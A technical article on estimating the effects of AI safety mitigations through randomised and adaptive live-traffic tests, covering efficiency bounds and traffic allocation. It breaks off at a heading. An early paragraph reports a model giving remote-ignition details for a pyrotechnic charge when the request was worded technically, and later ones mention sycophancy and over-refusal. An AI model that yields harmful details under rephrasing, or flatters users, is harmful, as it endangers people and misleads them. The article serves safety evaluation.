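# Adaptive assignment of AI safety mitigations in live traffic and the limits on estimating their effects

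## Testing a safety mitigation on live traffic

Companies that run AI chatbots keep changing them to make them less harmful, for instance by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or by adding a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. To learn how much harm a change prevents, a company can run a randomised test on live traffic. It randomly assigns conversations to the changed system or the old one and compares how often harm occurs in each. An adaptive test shifts traffic as results come in, usually toward the version that looks safer. There is a theoretical limit to how precise either kind of test can be. The central result, which the economist Jinyong Hahn published in 1998, gives the smallest possible variance for a well-behaved estimate of an average effect in large samples. Statisticians have since extended it to adaptive tests and to tests that must limit how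 many people they expose to the riskier version.

### Refusals, safe completions and classifiers

A mitigation is a change meant to reduce harm from an AI system. A 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, surveyed the methods in use. Some remove dangerous knowledge from the model, some shape its behaviour through training, and others detect and block harmful exchanges or restrict who gets access. Behavioural training and output filters suit a live test best, because a company can use them in some conversations and not in others.

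Refusal training teaches a model to answer safe requests in full and decline unsafe ones. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, showed that the model's decision can depend heavily on how a request is worded. They asked o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 supplied the numbers when the request was in dry technical terms, but refused when a request for the same information sounded slightly more sinister.

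Yuan and colleagues instead proposed safe-completion training, which judges the model's answer rather than the user's request. During reinforcement learning, one grading model scores each answer for safety, s, and another scores it for helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product h·s. A plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a curt refusal gets little, so training pushes the model to help as much as the policy allows. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5 and was still reporting gains in safe completion for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

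An output classifier is a separate model that reads the main model's answer, in some systems while the main model is still writing it, and triggers a block if the text looks harmful. Its effect is easier to isolate than that of either kind of training, because it leaves the main model unchanged, while retraining tends to change more than a model's safety.

### Why tests before release leave the effect open

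Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the style of safety training, safe completion or refusal. They gave both about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and graded four answers to each. On 2,000 prompts from the same pool, human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained one. But a test on a fixed list of prompts does not measure what users do next, such as rephrasing a request after a refusal, giving up, or continuing for another forty messages. The list also leaves out most traffic, so the three-point gain cannot be converted into a number of harms prevented per million conversations.

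Ordinary traffic contains very few of the cases that matter. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by the time of OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the 0.07% share had not changed, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

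Those are rates of distress, and bad answers to people in distress must be rarer. A newer figure is for answers instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate the company's harassment policy before other safeguards acted. OpenAI made the estimate by regenerating replies in past conversations, and warned that such estimates can have significant biases.

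Because ordinary traffic contains so few relevant cases, developers also test on cases they have picked for difficulty. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its test sets around conversations that existing models handled badly. For the GPT-5 update it deployed on 3 October 2025, OpenAI published both results on such hard sets and estimates for production traffic, so the two can be compared. The falls in failure rates on the hard sets are calculated from the pass rates that OpenAI gives.

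| Area | Undesired answers on the hard set, August to October version | Fall on the hard set | Estimated fall in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

If the production estimates are right, the hard sets overstated the improvement in two areas and came close in the third. OpenAI could not have identified those two areas from the hard-set results alone.

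Offline and online tests can give conflicting results about whether a model got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a decline on self-harm tests but no increase in undesirable responses during what it calls online experimentation. The same thing happened in August with GPT-5.6 Sol. On simulated self-harm conversations, 90.1% of its replies were within policy, down from 96.7% for the previous default model, so the violation rate tripled, but OpenAI again saw no increase online (*GPT-5.6*, 2026). OpenAI had also reported no increase online for GPT-5.5 Instant in May.

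The simulated users, whom OpenAI designed to be adversarial, may bring out failures that real users seldom meet, or the online test may have been too small to show the change. OpenAI published no sample sizes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the test was large enough. Suppose the older model mishandles 1% of the messages that show signs of suicidal thinking (an invented figure). At OpenAI's base rate, 200,000 messages would include about 100 of these, and the model would mishandle about one. A model with three times the failure rate would mishandle about three, too small a difference to tell the two models apart.

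### Arms, outcomes and what randomisation buys

A live test randomly assigns units to different versions of the system, called arms. A unit can be a message, a conversation or a user, and the company chooses which before the test starts. The control arm lacks the mitigation. The assignment A is 1 if a unit goes to the mitigated arm and 0 if it goes to control. The outcome Y measures harm as the company defines it, and here it is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. The covariates X are facts the company has before assignment, such as the language of the first message, the age of the account or a risk score for the opening request.

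Every unit has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome it would have under the mitigation and Y(0) the outcome it would have without. A live test normally shows only one of them, because a conversation goes to one arm and its other version never takes place. The average treatment effect is the mean difference over the whole population of traffic:

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

In a hypothetical chatbot test, harm occurs in 1% of conversations in the control arm and 0.25% in the mitigated arm. The effect is τ = 0.0025 − 0.01 = −0.0075, a reduction of 0.75 percentage points, or 7.5 harms prevented per thousand conversations. This 75% reduction is within the range OpenAI estimated for its October update. The 1% base rate keeps the arithmetic readable, but it is far higher than OpenAI's figures suggest for real harms. It also makes the effect easier to measure, since the same proportional reduction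 is harder to measure when harm is rarer.

The company can see E[Y | A = 1], the harm rate among conversations that got the mitigation. It wants E[Y(1)], the rate if every conversation had got it. When chance alone picks the arm, A carries no information about the potential outcomes, and so

E[Y | A = 1] = E[Y(1) | A = 1] = E[Y(1)]

The same reasoning covers the control arm, so the difference between the two observed rates estimates τ. (The first equality also needs each conversation's outcome to depend on its own arm and not on the arms of others.)

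Without randomisation, the second equality can fail badly. OpenAI has explained that ChatGPT re-routes sensitive conversations to safer models. This policy is sensible, but it invalidates any simple comparison between the models. Suppose all the harm in the invented chatbot arises in a risky tenth of conversations, at a rate of 10% without the mitigation and 2.5% with it. The averages over all traffic are still 1% and 0.25%. If a router sends exactly that tenth to the mitigated model, the company will observe harm in 2.5% of mitigated conversations and in none of the others. The mitigation would appear to cause all the harm, although it prevents three quarters of what would otherwise occur.

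Chance need not treat every conversation alike. The assignment probability, e(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x), is the chance that a unit with covariates x goes to the mitigated arm; statisticians call it the propensity score. A company might send 90% of risky conversations to the mitigated arm and half of the rest. If it records those probabilities, it can undo the imbalance by dividing each outcome by the probability of the arm that produced it. For the mitigated arm,

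E[A·Y / e(X)] = E[e(X)·E[Y(1) | X] / e(X)] = E[Y(1)]

This works only if e(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. The router in the example assigns the mitigation with probability exactly 1 or 0, so no weighting of its data can recover the mitigation's effect.

The choice of unit affects both what a harm rate means and whether a test's arms stay separate. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common per weekly user as per message, so a harm rate needs to name its unit. Randomizing individual messages can put one conversation in both arms, and its outcome then can't be attributed to either. Randomizing conversations lets a user who meets a refusal open a new conversation and land in the other arm. Users do retry refused requests. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how people react to refusals, traced one odd result to persistent users doing so. Randomizing users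 avoids both problems but leaves fewer units to compare. For some mitigations, it is the only sensible choice. The safety summaries in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones, so a user's conversations can't be split between arms.

### What companies have published

OpenAI's 65% is hard to classify under these definitions. The company describes it as an estimated fall in production traffic, and a footnote gives the baseline as the GPT-5 version of 15 August. OpenAI does not mention randomisation, a sample size or a margin of error in the footnote or the addendum. The figure most likely comes from comparing traffic before and after the update, though this is a guess. Such a comparison would mix the new model's effect with everything else that changed in those weeks. Around the same time,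 OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, introduced the re-routing and added reminders to take breaks. For self-harm, it credits the fall to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together. The figure may well be close to the truth, but it does not isolate the effect of one mitigation.

Rare cases are also hard to count. In another footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. If one message in 10,000 is a true case, a classifier that catches 99% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about ten false alarms for each true case it catches.

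OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains the clearest public example of a randomised live test of a model's safety. Earlier that year, OpenAI had rolled back a version of GPT-4o for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. In early A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions, OpenAI found sycophancy 69% less common in GPT-5's main model than in GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI gives no traffic shares, sample sizes or uncertainty intervals for these figures. The two models also differ in much more than their training against flattery.

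No developer appears to have published a live randomised test in which refusal training was the only difference between the arms. Yuan and colleagues report a "production comparison" of o3 with GPT-5, but they graded new answers to stored prompts. The Frontier Model Forum lists red-teaming (paying experts to attack the system), bug bounties and monitoring after release among the ways to assess a mitigation, but not randomised live tests. Meta, however, recommends such tests in its *Deployment guides* for Llama models, for purposes that include determining whether a fine-tuned model is safer in production.

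Kireyev explains part of the gap. To test a refusal policy, a company must deliberately answer some of the risky prompts that it would otherwise refuse, which is hard to defend. Firms that build on another company's model cannot adjust its refusals at all. Kireyev instead uses the randomness in how models write. Given nearly identical prompts, the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and old logs record what the user did next. For about half of the deployed models that the method could measure precisely, a refusal clearly lowered the share of users who continued, by 3 to 17 percentage points. These estimates do not measure the harm that refusing prevents. The method also relies on the assumption that nothing beyond the prompt's content and risk score influences both the refusal and the user's reaction. Randomisation would make this assumption unnecessary. Other work is further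 from live use. For example, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compares styles of refusal by how recruited participants rate them.

The ethical objection to withholding a mitigation from some users is weaker when the mitigation is new than when it is established. Before launch, no user has the mitigation, so a test that gives it to half of users puts nobody at more risk than before. The objection becomes stronger if the company keeps withholding the mitigation once the results start to favour it.

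### Rollouts, fixed shares and adaptive assignment

Companies usually release a change in stages. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that might run from verified commercial customers to researchers to the general public. This is a good way to catch disasters early, but it makes the change's effect hard to measure because the groups make different kinds of requests, so their harm rates will differ regardless of the change.

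Some companies choose at random who gets the new version and raise its share of traffic each week. Each week is then a valid small experiment, but pooling the weeks without adjusting for the changing share can bias the estimated effect. Suppose harm in the control arm is 0.5% in the first week and 1.5% in the second, with equal total traffic in both, and the mitigation always prevents three quarters of it. The company gives the mitigated arm 10% of traffic in the first week and 90% in the second. Over the two weeks combined, harm occurs in 0.6% of control conversations and 0.35% of mitigated ones. The apparent reduction is 0.25 percentage points, but the true average reduction is 0.75. Weighting each conversation by the inverse of the probability of being assigned to its arm that week corrects the estimate.

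A randomised test with fixed shares avoids the problem because the assignment probabilities stay constant. *MatchLM2Lite* (2026) describes such a test of a new classifier for detecting copied videos on a short-video platform. For two weeks, the company randomly assigned users in 10% of its traffic to the old classifier or the new one. The new classifier reduced the rate at which people viewed copied videos by 2.5%, with no significant change in how long they stayed on the platform. Copied videos are a mild harm, but the paper reports the unit of assignment, treatment arms, traffic share, duration and outcome, which is more than OpenAI has disclosed about its own live tests.

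In adaptive assignment, the probabilities of assignment to each arm depend on outcomes observed earlier in the same experiment. A rollout that a manager speeds up because the early numbers look good is adaptive, even if nobody planned it. A planned version for the invented chatbot might begin with an even split. After 20,000 conversations, the company would expect about 100 harms in the control arm and 25 in the mitigated arm, and it might then send 80% of traffic to the mitigated arm. One conversation in five would then run the higher risk, down from one in two. But control data would arrive at two fifths of the earlier rate, and the company needs data from both arms to estimate the difference between them.

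## The Hahn bound on the precision of an average effect

The precision of a live test depends on how much traffic goes to each arm, how much harm varies within each arm, and how much of that variation the company could have predicted. Hahn's bound combines these three factors into one number, V. In a large test of n conversations, the variance of a well-behaved estimate of τ is at least about V/n, so its standard error is at least about √(V/n). The bound extends an older result for models with only one unknown number.

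### The Cramér–Rao bound for a single harm rate

Suppose the company wants only the control arm's harm rate, p. The score is the derivative, with respect to p, of the logarithm of the probability of one observation. A harmful conversation has probability p, so its score is 1/p. A harmless one has probability 1 − p and score −1/(1 − p). One expression covers both cases:

s(Y) = (Y − p) / (p(1 − p))

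The score has a mean of zero. Its variance is called the information, and here it equals 1/(p(1 − p)). Information is high when a small change in the unknown number would noticeably change the data.

The Cramér–Rao bound, which dates from the 1940s, limits any unbiased estimate from n independent observations. If θ is the unknown number, I(θ) the information and ψ(θ) the quantity of interest, then

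variance ≥ ψ′(θ)² / (n·I(θ))

For a harm rate p estimated from n conversations, the lower bound on the variance is p(1 − p)/n. The observed share of harmful conversations has exactly this variance, so no unbiased estimator is more precise. With a 1% harm rate and 50,000 control conversations, the standard error is 0.044 percentage points.

### The least favourable path

Harm in real traffic may depend on the language, the account and the opening request in ways that no short formula describes. A model that allows every such pattern has infinitely many unknowns, and the Cramér–Rao bound does not apply to it directly. Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning*, explains the way around this, which goes back to Charles Stein in 1956. Let z stand for everything the company records about one conversation (X, A and Y), and let p(z) be its true distribution.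 Now bend that distribution slightly:

p_ε(z) = p(z)·(1 + ε·h(z))

Here h is any bounded function that averages zero, and ε is a small number. At ε = 0 the formula gives the true distribution. As ε grows, conversations with positive h become more common and those with negative h become rarer. This family is called a one-parameter submodel because ε is its only unknown. Its score at ε = 0 is h(z), and its information there is E[h(Z)²]. The family is used only in proofs and can't be used to analyse data, because writing it down requires knowing the true distribution.

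If the company knew that the truth lay somewhere on this path, estimating τ would be no harder than it is without that knowledge. So the Cramér–Rao bound for the path is also a lower bound for the original problem. Each choice of h gives a lower bound. The largest is the semiparametric efficiency bound, and the path that produces it is called the least favourable submodel.

The invented chatbot shows how much the choice of path matters. In this example, conversations are split evenly between control and mitigation, there are no covariates, and harm occurs in 1% of control conversations and 0.25% of mitigated ones. The paths below differ in how they let the two harm rates vary.

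| What varies along the path | Lower bound on n × variance |
|---|---|
| Only the mitigated arm's harm rate | 0.0050 |
| Both rates, by equal amounts in opposite directions | 0.0159 |
| Only the control arm's harm rate | 0.0198 |
| Both rates in opposite directions, the control rate about four times as fast | 0.0248 |

The last path is the least favourable. The control rate changes faster along it because harm varies more in the control arm, which makes a change there harder to detect.

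### Hahn's formula and its derivation

Hahn (1998), in *On the Role of the Propensity Score in Efficient Semiparametric Estimation*, worked out this bound for the average treatment effect when outcomes may depend on the covariates in almost any way. The formula needs a few symbols. Among units with covariates x, μ₁(x) is the mean outcome under the mitigation and μ₀(x) the mean outcome without it, and τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) is the effect. The variances of the outcome in the two arms, again among units with covariates x, are σ₁²(x) and σ₀²(x). The assignment probability is e(x), as before. The bound is

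V(e) = Var(τ(X)) + E[σ₁²(X)/e(X)] + E[σ₀²(X)/(1 − e(X))]

The first term arises because a mitigation may help some kinds of traffic more than others, and a sample contains a random mix of them. Changing the split does not affect this term. The other two terms are the variance in harm that the covariates do not predict in each arm, divided by that arm's share of traffic. If 90% of some kind of traffic goes to the mitigated arm, the control variance for that traffic is multiplied by ten. If all of it goes there, as with the router for risky conversations, the bound is infinite. The company chooses e(x), so it can look for the split that minimizes V, called the Neyman allocation.

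Hahn derived the bound by assuming that the units are independent draws from one distribution. Armstrong (2026) points out in *Asymptotic Efficiency Bounds for a Class of Experimental Designs* that adaptive tests violate this assumption because later assignments depend on earlier outcomes.

The derivation rests on a single function, φ, the efficient influence function. For a smooth quantity such as τ, the same φ gives the rate of change along every path:

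dτ/dε at ε = 0 equals E[φ(Z)·h(Z)]

Roughly, φ(z) measures how much τ would shift if conversations like z became slightly more common. The Cramér–Rao bound for the path h, before dividing by n, is E[φh]²/E[h²]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is at most E[φ²], with equality when h = φ. So the largest lower bound is the variance of φ, and the least favourable path perturbs the true distribution in the direction of φ.

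Kennedy gives a quick way to find φ: pretend that the covariates take finitely many values, and apply the product rule as if influence functions were derivatives. Write f(x) for the share of traffic with covariates x. The mean outcome under the mitigation is the sum of μ₁(x)·f(x) over all x, and each factor has a simple influence function:

- for μ₁(x), it is (Y − μ₁(x)) / (f(x)·e(x)) for mitigated units with covariates x, and zero for all others;
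- for f(x), it is 1 − f(x) for units with covariates x, and −f(x) for all others.

The product rule and the sum over x give A(Y − μ₁(X))/e(X) + μ₁(X) − E[Y(1)]. The control arm works the same way, and subtracting its function gives

φ = A(Y − μ₁(X))/e(X) − (1 − A)(Y − μ₀(X))/(1 − e(X)) + τ(X) − τ

No unit is in both arms, so the product of the first two pieces is always zero. Both pieces also average zero once X and A are fixed, so neither correlates with τ(X) − τ. The variance of the sum is therefore the sum of the three variances. A fraction e(X) of units at X are in the mitigated arm, so the first piece has variance E[e(X)·σ₁²(X)/e(X)²] = E[σ₁²(X)/e(X)]. The second piece adds the matching term for the control arm, and the third adds Var(τ(X)). The total is Hahn's formula.

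### The chatbot example, with and without a risk flag

Without covariates, τ(X) is constant and the first term of V disappears. Harm is a yes-or-no outcome, so its variance in each arm is the harm rate times one minus the harm rate. At an even split,

V = (0.0025 × 0.9975)/0.5 + (0.01 × 0.99)/0.5 ≈ 0.0248

With 100,000 conversations, the standard error is √(0.0248/100,000) ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. The effect is 0.75 points, about fifteen times as large. If both harm rates were a hundred times lower, the same test would have a standard error of about 0.005 points and an effect of 0.0075 points, only about 1.5 times as large. The company would then need ten million conversations for the effect to be fifteen times the standard error again.

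Now suppose that a classifier reads each opening request before assignment and flags 2% of them. Harm occurs in 40% of flagged conversations in the control arm and 10% in the mitigated arm. In the rest of the traffic the rates are 0.2% and 0.05%. The overall rates hardly change, at 0.996% and 0.249%. The three terms of the bound are now

- Var(τ(X)) = 0.02 × 0.98 × (0.30 − 0.0015)² ≈ 0.0017
- E[σ₁²(X)/e(X)] ≈ 0.0046
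- E[σ₀²(X)/(1 − e(X))] ≈ 0.0135

and V falls to about 0.0198. The standard error for 100,000 conversations drops from 0.050 to 0.045 percentage points. The company would otherwise have needed about a quarter more traffic for the same gain.

A raw difference between the two arms' harm rates gets none of this benefit. Of 100,000 conversations, about 2,000 are flagged, and chance rarely splits them exactly in half. A typical deviation is 22, so the control arm might get 1,022 flagged conversations and the mitigated arm 978. Compared with an exact split, this adds about nine harms to the control arm and removes about two from the mitigated arm. The raw difference then overstates the mitigation's benefit by about 0.02 percentage points because of an imbalance that the company can see in its own records. With equal assignment probabilities, this kind of imbalance adds Var(μ₁(X) + μ₀(X)) to V, about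 0.0049 here. The extra term is zero only if μ₁(x) + μ₀(x) is the same for all traffic, which is generally not true when the covariates predict harm.

Most of V comes from uncertainty about which flagged conversations will go wrong, which is why the gain is not larger even though the flagged 2% of traffic accounts for 80% of the harm. If the classifier had to flag 8% of traffic to catch the same 80% of harm, the gain would be smaller, with V falling by only about 4%.

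### Estimators that reach the bound

Hahn proposed an estimator that fills in missing outcomes by predicting each unit's outcome under both arms from its covariates. It then averages the difference between the two predictions over all units. To make the predictions, Hahn estimated three functions of the covariates: the mean of A·Y, the mean of (1 − A)·Y and the assignment probability. Dividing the first by the third gives the predicted outcome under the mitigation, and dividing the second by one minus the third gives the prediction under control. Imbens, in *Nonparametric Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Under Exogeneity*, notes that estimating μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) directly also works. With a single flag as the covariate, the method computes the difference in harm rates between arms among flagged conversations and among the rest, then averages the two differences with weights of 2% and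 98%.

Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, showed that inverse weighting reaches the bound when it uses estimated assignment probabilities instead of the true ones. Weighting by the true probabilities also gives an unbiased estimate, but generally a less precise one. This is puzzling at first, because it means the company can gain precision by estimating probabilities it already knows.

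The imbalance in the sample explains the puzzle. The true probability is one half, so true weights count each of the 978 flagged mitigated conversations twice, making them represent 1,956 conversations when the sample contained 2,000. Weights based on the estimated probability, 978/2,000, restore the right total. They correct for the gap between 978 and the 1,000 expected under the design, so the company has not really thrown away its knowledge of the true probability. Hirano and colleagues point out that, once the counts are fixed, only the estimate with true weights is biased.

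Their general theorem requires the assignment probability to stay away from 0 and 1 and to be a smooth function of the covariates, with at least seven derivatives for every covariate. For observational data with ten covariates, that means seventy derivatives, which nobody could check. In a randomised test with an even split, the probability is constant, so the smoothness condition holds automatically.

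The AIPW estimator (augmented inverse probability weighting) comes straight from φ. Replace μ₁ and μ₀ by predictions m₁ and m₀, and choose the estimate of τ that makes the sample average of φ zero:

estimate = average of [ m₁(X) − m₀(X) + A(Y − m₁(X))/e(X) − (1 − A)(Y − m₀(X))/(1 − e(X)) ]

The first two terms are a prediction of the effect. The other two correct it using the differences between the outcomes the company observed and the predictions for those outcomes. If m₁ and m₀ are the observed harm rates by flag and arm, AIPW gives exactly the same number as imputation or estimated weights.

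With many covariates the methods differ, and AIPW has an advantage in a randomised test. Kennedy shows that its bias depends on the product of the errors in the assignment probabilities and the predicted outcomes. A company that set the probabilities itself knows them exactly, so bad predictions reduce precision without causing bias, provided the company trains the prediction model on different data from the data it uses to correct the predictions. In *Efficient Semiparametric Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Under Covariate Adaptive Randomization*, Rafi (2023) proved that in stratified experiments this approach reaches the bound under the same weak conditions needed to derive it. In Rafi's simulations, using covariates beyond the strata cut mean squared error by 13% across the designs and by at most 40%. The 20% in the chatbot example is in that range, though it comes from rates chosen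 for illustration.

Ordinary regression adjustment is less reliable. Rafi cites work by David Freedman showing that it can make the estimate less precise than the raw difference if the regression forces the covariates to have the same relationship with the outcome in both arms. Letting the relationship differ by arm prevents this in large samples.

A company can also prevent the imbalance by randomising within small groups of similar units. *On the Efficiency of Highly Stratified Experiments* (2023) shows that such designs reach the bound with a simple estimator, as long as the grouping includes all useful covariates. For the chatbot, the company could pair flagged conversations as they arrive and assign one from each pair to each arm at random.

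### When knowing the assignment probabilities helps

In a randomised test the company knows e(x) because it chose it, whereas an analyst working from old logs usually has to estimate it. Hahn proved that V for the average effect is the same in both cases, so knowing e(x) does not lower the bound.

Not knowing e(x) adds paths along which the assignment probabilities vary. The scores of these paths have the form (A − e(X))·g(X) for some function g. The efficient influence function φ is uncorrelated with all of these scores, so τ doesn't change along the added paths, and they can't raise the bound.

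The answer changes if the company wants the average effect among the units that got the mitigation, τ_T = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1]. For this quantity, known probabilities do lower the bound. Writing q for the overall share of units in the mitigated arm, the difference is

E[(τ(X) − τ_T)²·e(X)(1 − e(X))] / q²

In the flagged example with an even split, τ_T and τ are equal because the mitigated arm is a random half of the traffic. The bound for τ_T is 0.0198 if the analyst knows the split and 0.0216, about 9% more, if the analyst does not.

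Hahn attributed the value of knowing the assignment probability to "dimension reduction", because the probability condenses many covariates into one number, and adjusting for that number is enough to remove bias. Frölich (2002), in *What is the Value of Knowing the Propensity Score*, argued instead that knowing the probabilities helps the analyst estimate how the covariates are distributed. To estimate τ_T, the analyst needs the share of mitigated traffic that is flagged. If the analyst knows that assignment is an even coin flip, that share is the same as in all traffic, and the analyst can use all 100,000 conversations to estimate it. Otherwise the analyst can use only the 50,000 mitigated conversations, and the term Var(τ(X)) counts twice.

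Frölich's explanation seems better. The difference between the bounds appears even with a single yes-or-no flag, where there are no dimensions to reduce. It also disappears if the mitigation has the same effect on all traffic, in which case the mix of covariates wouldn't matter.

By the same reasoning, as Hirano and colleagues point out, a company that knows the assignment probabilities can estimate the expected outcome for units in the mitigated arm more precisely by reweighting the arm's data than by taking a plain average. For example, it can reweight the data so that the 978 flagged conversations count as 1,000.

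### What kind of limit this is

Hahn's theorem covers regular estimators. An estimator is regular if its error, multiplied by √n, keeps the same large-sample distribution when the truth shifts by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Shifts of that size are too small for the data to detect reliably, so it is reasonable to require that they not affect this distribution. V is the smallest possible large-sample variance for these estimators. *On the Efficiency of Highly Stratified Experiments* adds that the limit holds not only for squared error but for any other penalty that is symmetric and grows with the size of the error.

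Some estimators that are not regular beat the bound at particular values of the true effect. Joseph Hodges's classic example replaces an ordinary estimate with zero whenever it is close to zero. The threshold for "close" shrinks as the test grows, but more slowly than the standard error does. If the true effect is exactly zero, a large enough test yields an estimate of zero almost every time, and the estimator's variance is far below V/n. If the true effect is anything else, the ordinary estimate stays unchanged in a large enough test, so there is no gain in precision.

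A common choice of threshold for this trick is √V divided by the fourth root of n, which is 0.89 percentage points for the 100,000 conversations in the chatbot test. The true effect is 0.75 points, so the company would report no effect in more than 99% of such tests, even though the mitigation prevents three quarters of all harm. With a million conversations, the threshold would fall to 0.50 points and the company would find this effect but miss smaller ones.

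*The costs and benefits of uniformly valid causal inference* (2021) describes the general trade-off. A superefficient estimator beats the bound only when an extra restriction holds, here that the effect is zero, and its stated uncertainty isn't reliable for every true effect near zero. *A nonparametric super-efficient estimator of the average treatment effect* (2019) proposes such an estimator for the problem Hahn studied. It replaces the assignment probability given all covariates with the probability given only the predicted outcomes. In a test with one fixed split for everyone, those two probabilities are equal, so the method offers no gain.

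A second version of the limit, called local asymptotic minimax, needs no condition on the estimator at all. It judges an estimator by its worst performance over all distributions Q within a small distance δ of the true distribution P. In the form that Kennedy gives, every sequence of estimators satisfies

inf over δ > 0 of lim inf as n → ∞ of sup over Q within δ of P of n·E_Q[(estimate − τ(Q))²] ≥ V

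The worst mean squared error in the neighbourhood can't stay below V/n as the test grows, however small the neighbourhood is. Hodges's estimator does very well when the true effect is zero but badly when it is close to zero. In the 100,000-conversation test, its mean squared error is more than 200 times V/n when the true effect is −0.75 points. This version of the bound matters more for a safety test because a company can't know in advance that the true effect is one at which such an estimator does well.

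Both versions describe what happens as n grows without limit. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) notes that the bound for a single path coincides with the finite-sample Cramér–Rao bound for unbiased estimators. That is still only a lower limit, and no method is guaranteed to get close to V/n in a test of a given size. In a chatbot test with 2,000 conversations, the expected number of harms in the mitigated arm would be only 2.5, with an 8% chance of seeing none. If none occurred, the estimated variance in that arm would be zero, and the usual standard error would be too small. Imbens also warns that large-sample approximations can be poor when there are many covariates, and that an estimator that reaches the bound in theory is not necessarily the best in practice.

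The bound also puts no limit on bias. As Kennedy notes, the theory applies to a quantity defined from the observed data, whether or not that quantity is the intended causal effect. Suppose the company counts harm with a grader that misses half the cases in each arm. The measured effect would be a reduction of 0.375 percentage points instead of the true 0.75. With 100 million conversations, the standard error would be below 0.002 points, but the estimate would still be wrong by 0.375 points.

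## How to split traffic for precision, with and without limits on exposure

In Hahn's formula, the company controls only the assignment probability e(x), and a short calculation gives the value that minimizes V.

### The Neyman allocation

For units with covariates x, the part of V that depends on the split is σ₁²(x)/e(x) + σ₀²(x)/(1 − e(x)). With no limits on exposure, the company can minimise this separately for each kind of traffic. Setting the derivative with respect to e(x) to zero gives

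σ₁²(x)/e(x)² = σ₀²(x)/(1 − e(x))²

and so

e*(x) = σ₁(x) / (σ₁(x) + σ₀(x))

This is the Neyman allocation: each arm's share is proportional to the standard deviation of its outcomes. An extra conversation helps more in the arm whose outcomes vary more, and at e* it helps equally in both. The bound at this split is

V* = Var(τ(X)) + E[(σ₁(X) + σ₀(X))²]

Without covariates, the proportional cost of using some other split e is

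V(e)/V* − 1 = (e − e*)² / (e(1 − e))

The cost is small near the best split and grows without limit as either arm's share approaches zero.

In the chatbot example, the standard deviations are 0.0995 in the control arm and 0.0499 in the mitigated arm, so the best split sends about 67% of traffic to the control arm. This lowers V only from 0.0248 under an even split to 0.0223, which means an even split requires 11% more traffic for the same precision. Sending 80% of traffic to the control arm also requires about 11% more than the best split.

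An even split never needs more than twice the traffic of the best split for the same precision, as *How Wrong Can a Rank-Based Sample-Size Calculation Be?* (2026) points out. If one arm's standard deviation is r times the other's, the exact factor is 2(1 + r²)/(1 + r)². *When and How to Pilot* (2026) puts the extra traffic at 4% when r is 1.5. For rare harms, the standard deviation is close to the square root of the harm rate, so r depends only on the proportion of harm that the mitigation prevents.

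| Proportion of harm prevented | Best share for the control arm | Extra traffic an even split needs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 3% |
| 75% | 67% | 11% |
| 90% | 76% | 27% |
| 99% | 91% | 67% |

Covariates improve precision only slightly. With the classifier that flags 2% of opening requests, the best split sends 62% of flagged conversations and 67% of the rest to the control arm, and V falls from 0.0198 to 0.0186.

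### From census districts to experiments

The rule comes from survey sampling. Neyman (1934) considered how to divide a sample of fixed size among the strata of a population, and split the variance of the estimate into three terms. Only one term depends on the division, and it is zero when each stratum's sample is proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation. Neyman had used such adjustments in a survey of the Polish working class, because some districts had many workers and others almost none.

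*Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling* (Fienberg and Tanur, 1995) reports that the Russian statistician Alexander Tchouproff published the rule in 1923, before Neyman, who did not credit him. The paper also describes how Neyman connected experiments to surveys, which explains why a survey rule applies to both. He pictured an experiment as drawing balls from urns, one urn per treatment, where drawing a unit's ball from one urn makes it disappear from the others. Each arm is then a random sample of the potential outcomes under one treatment.

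Hahn, Hirano and Karlan (2009), in *Adaptive Experimental Design Using the Propensity Score*, applied the rule to Hahn's bound. They proposed estimating the variances from the first wave of an experiment, then choosing the second wave's assignment probabilities to minimise V. One example used data from a test of 50,083 fundraising letters, two thirds of which offered to match the donation because the charity had insisted on that share. The best split, which offered the match to 57% of donors in Republican-voting states and 49% of donors elsewhere, would have given the same precision with 4,558 fewer letters. When Hahn and colleagues kept the overall share at two thirds and varied it only by state, the gain was 0.04%.

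Almost all the benefit came from abandoning the two-thirds share. Based on the variances in the paper, an even split would have captured about 92% of that benefit.

### Which arm is noisier

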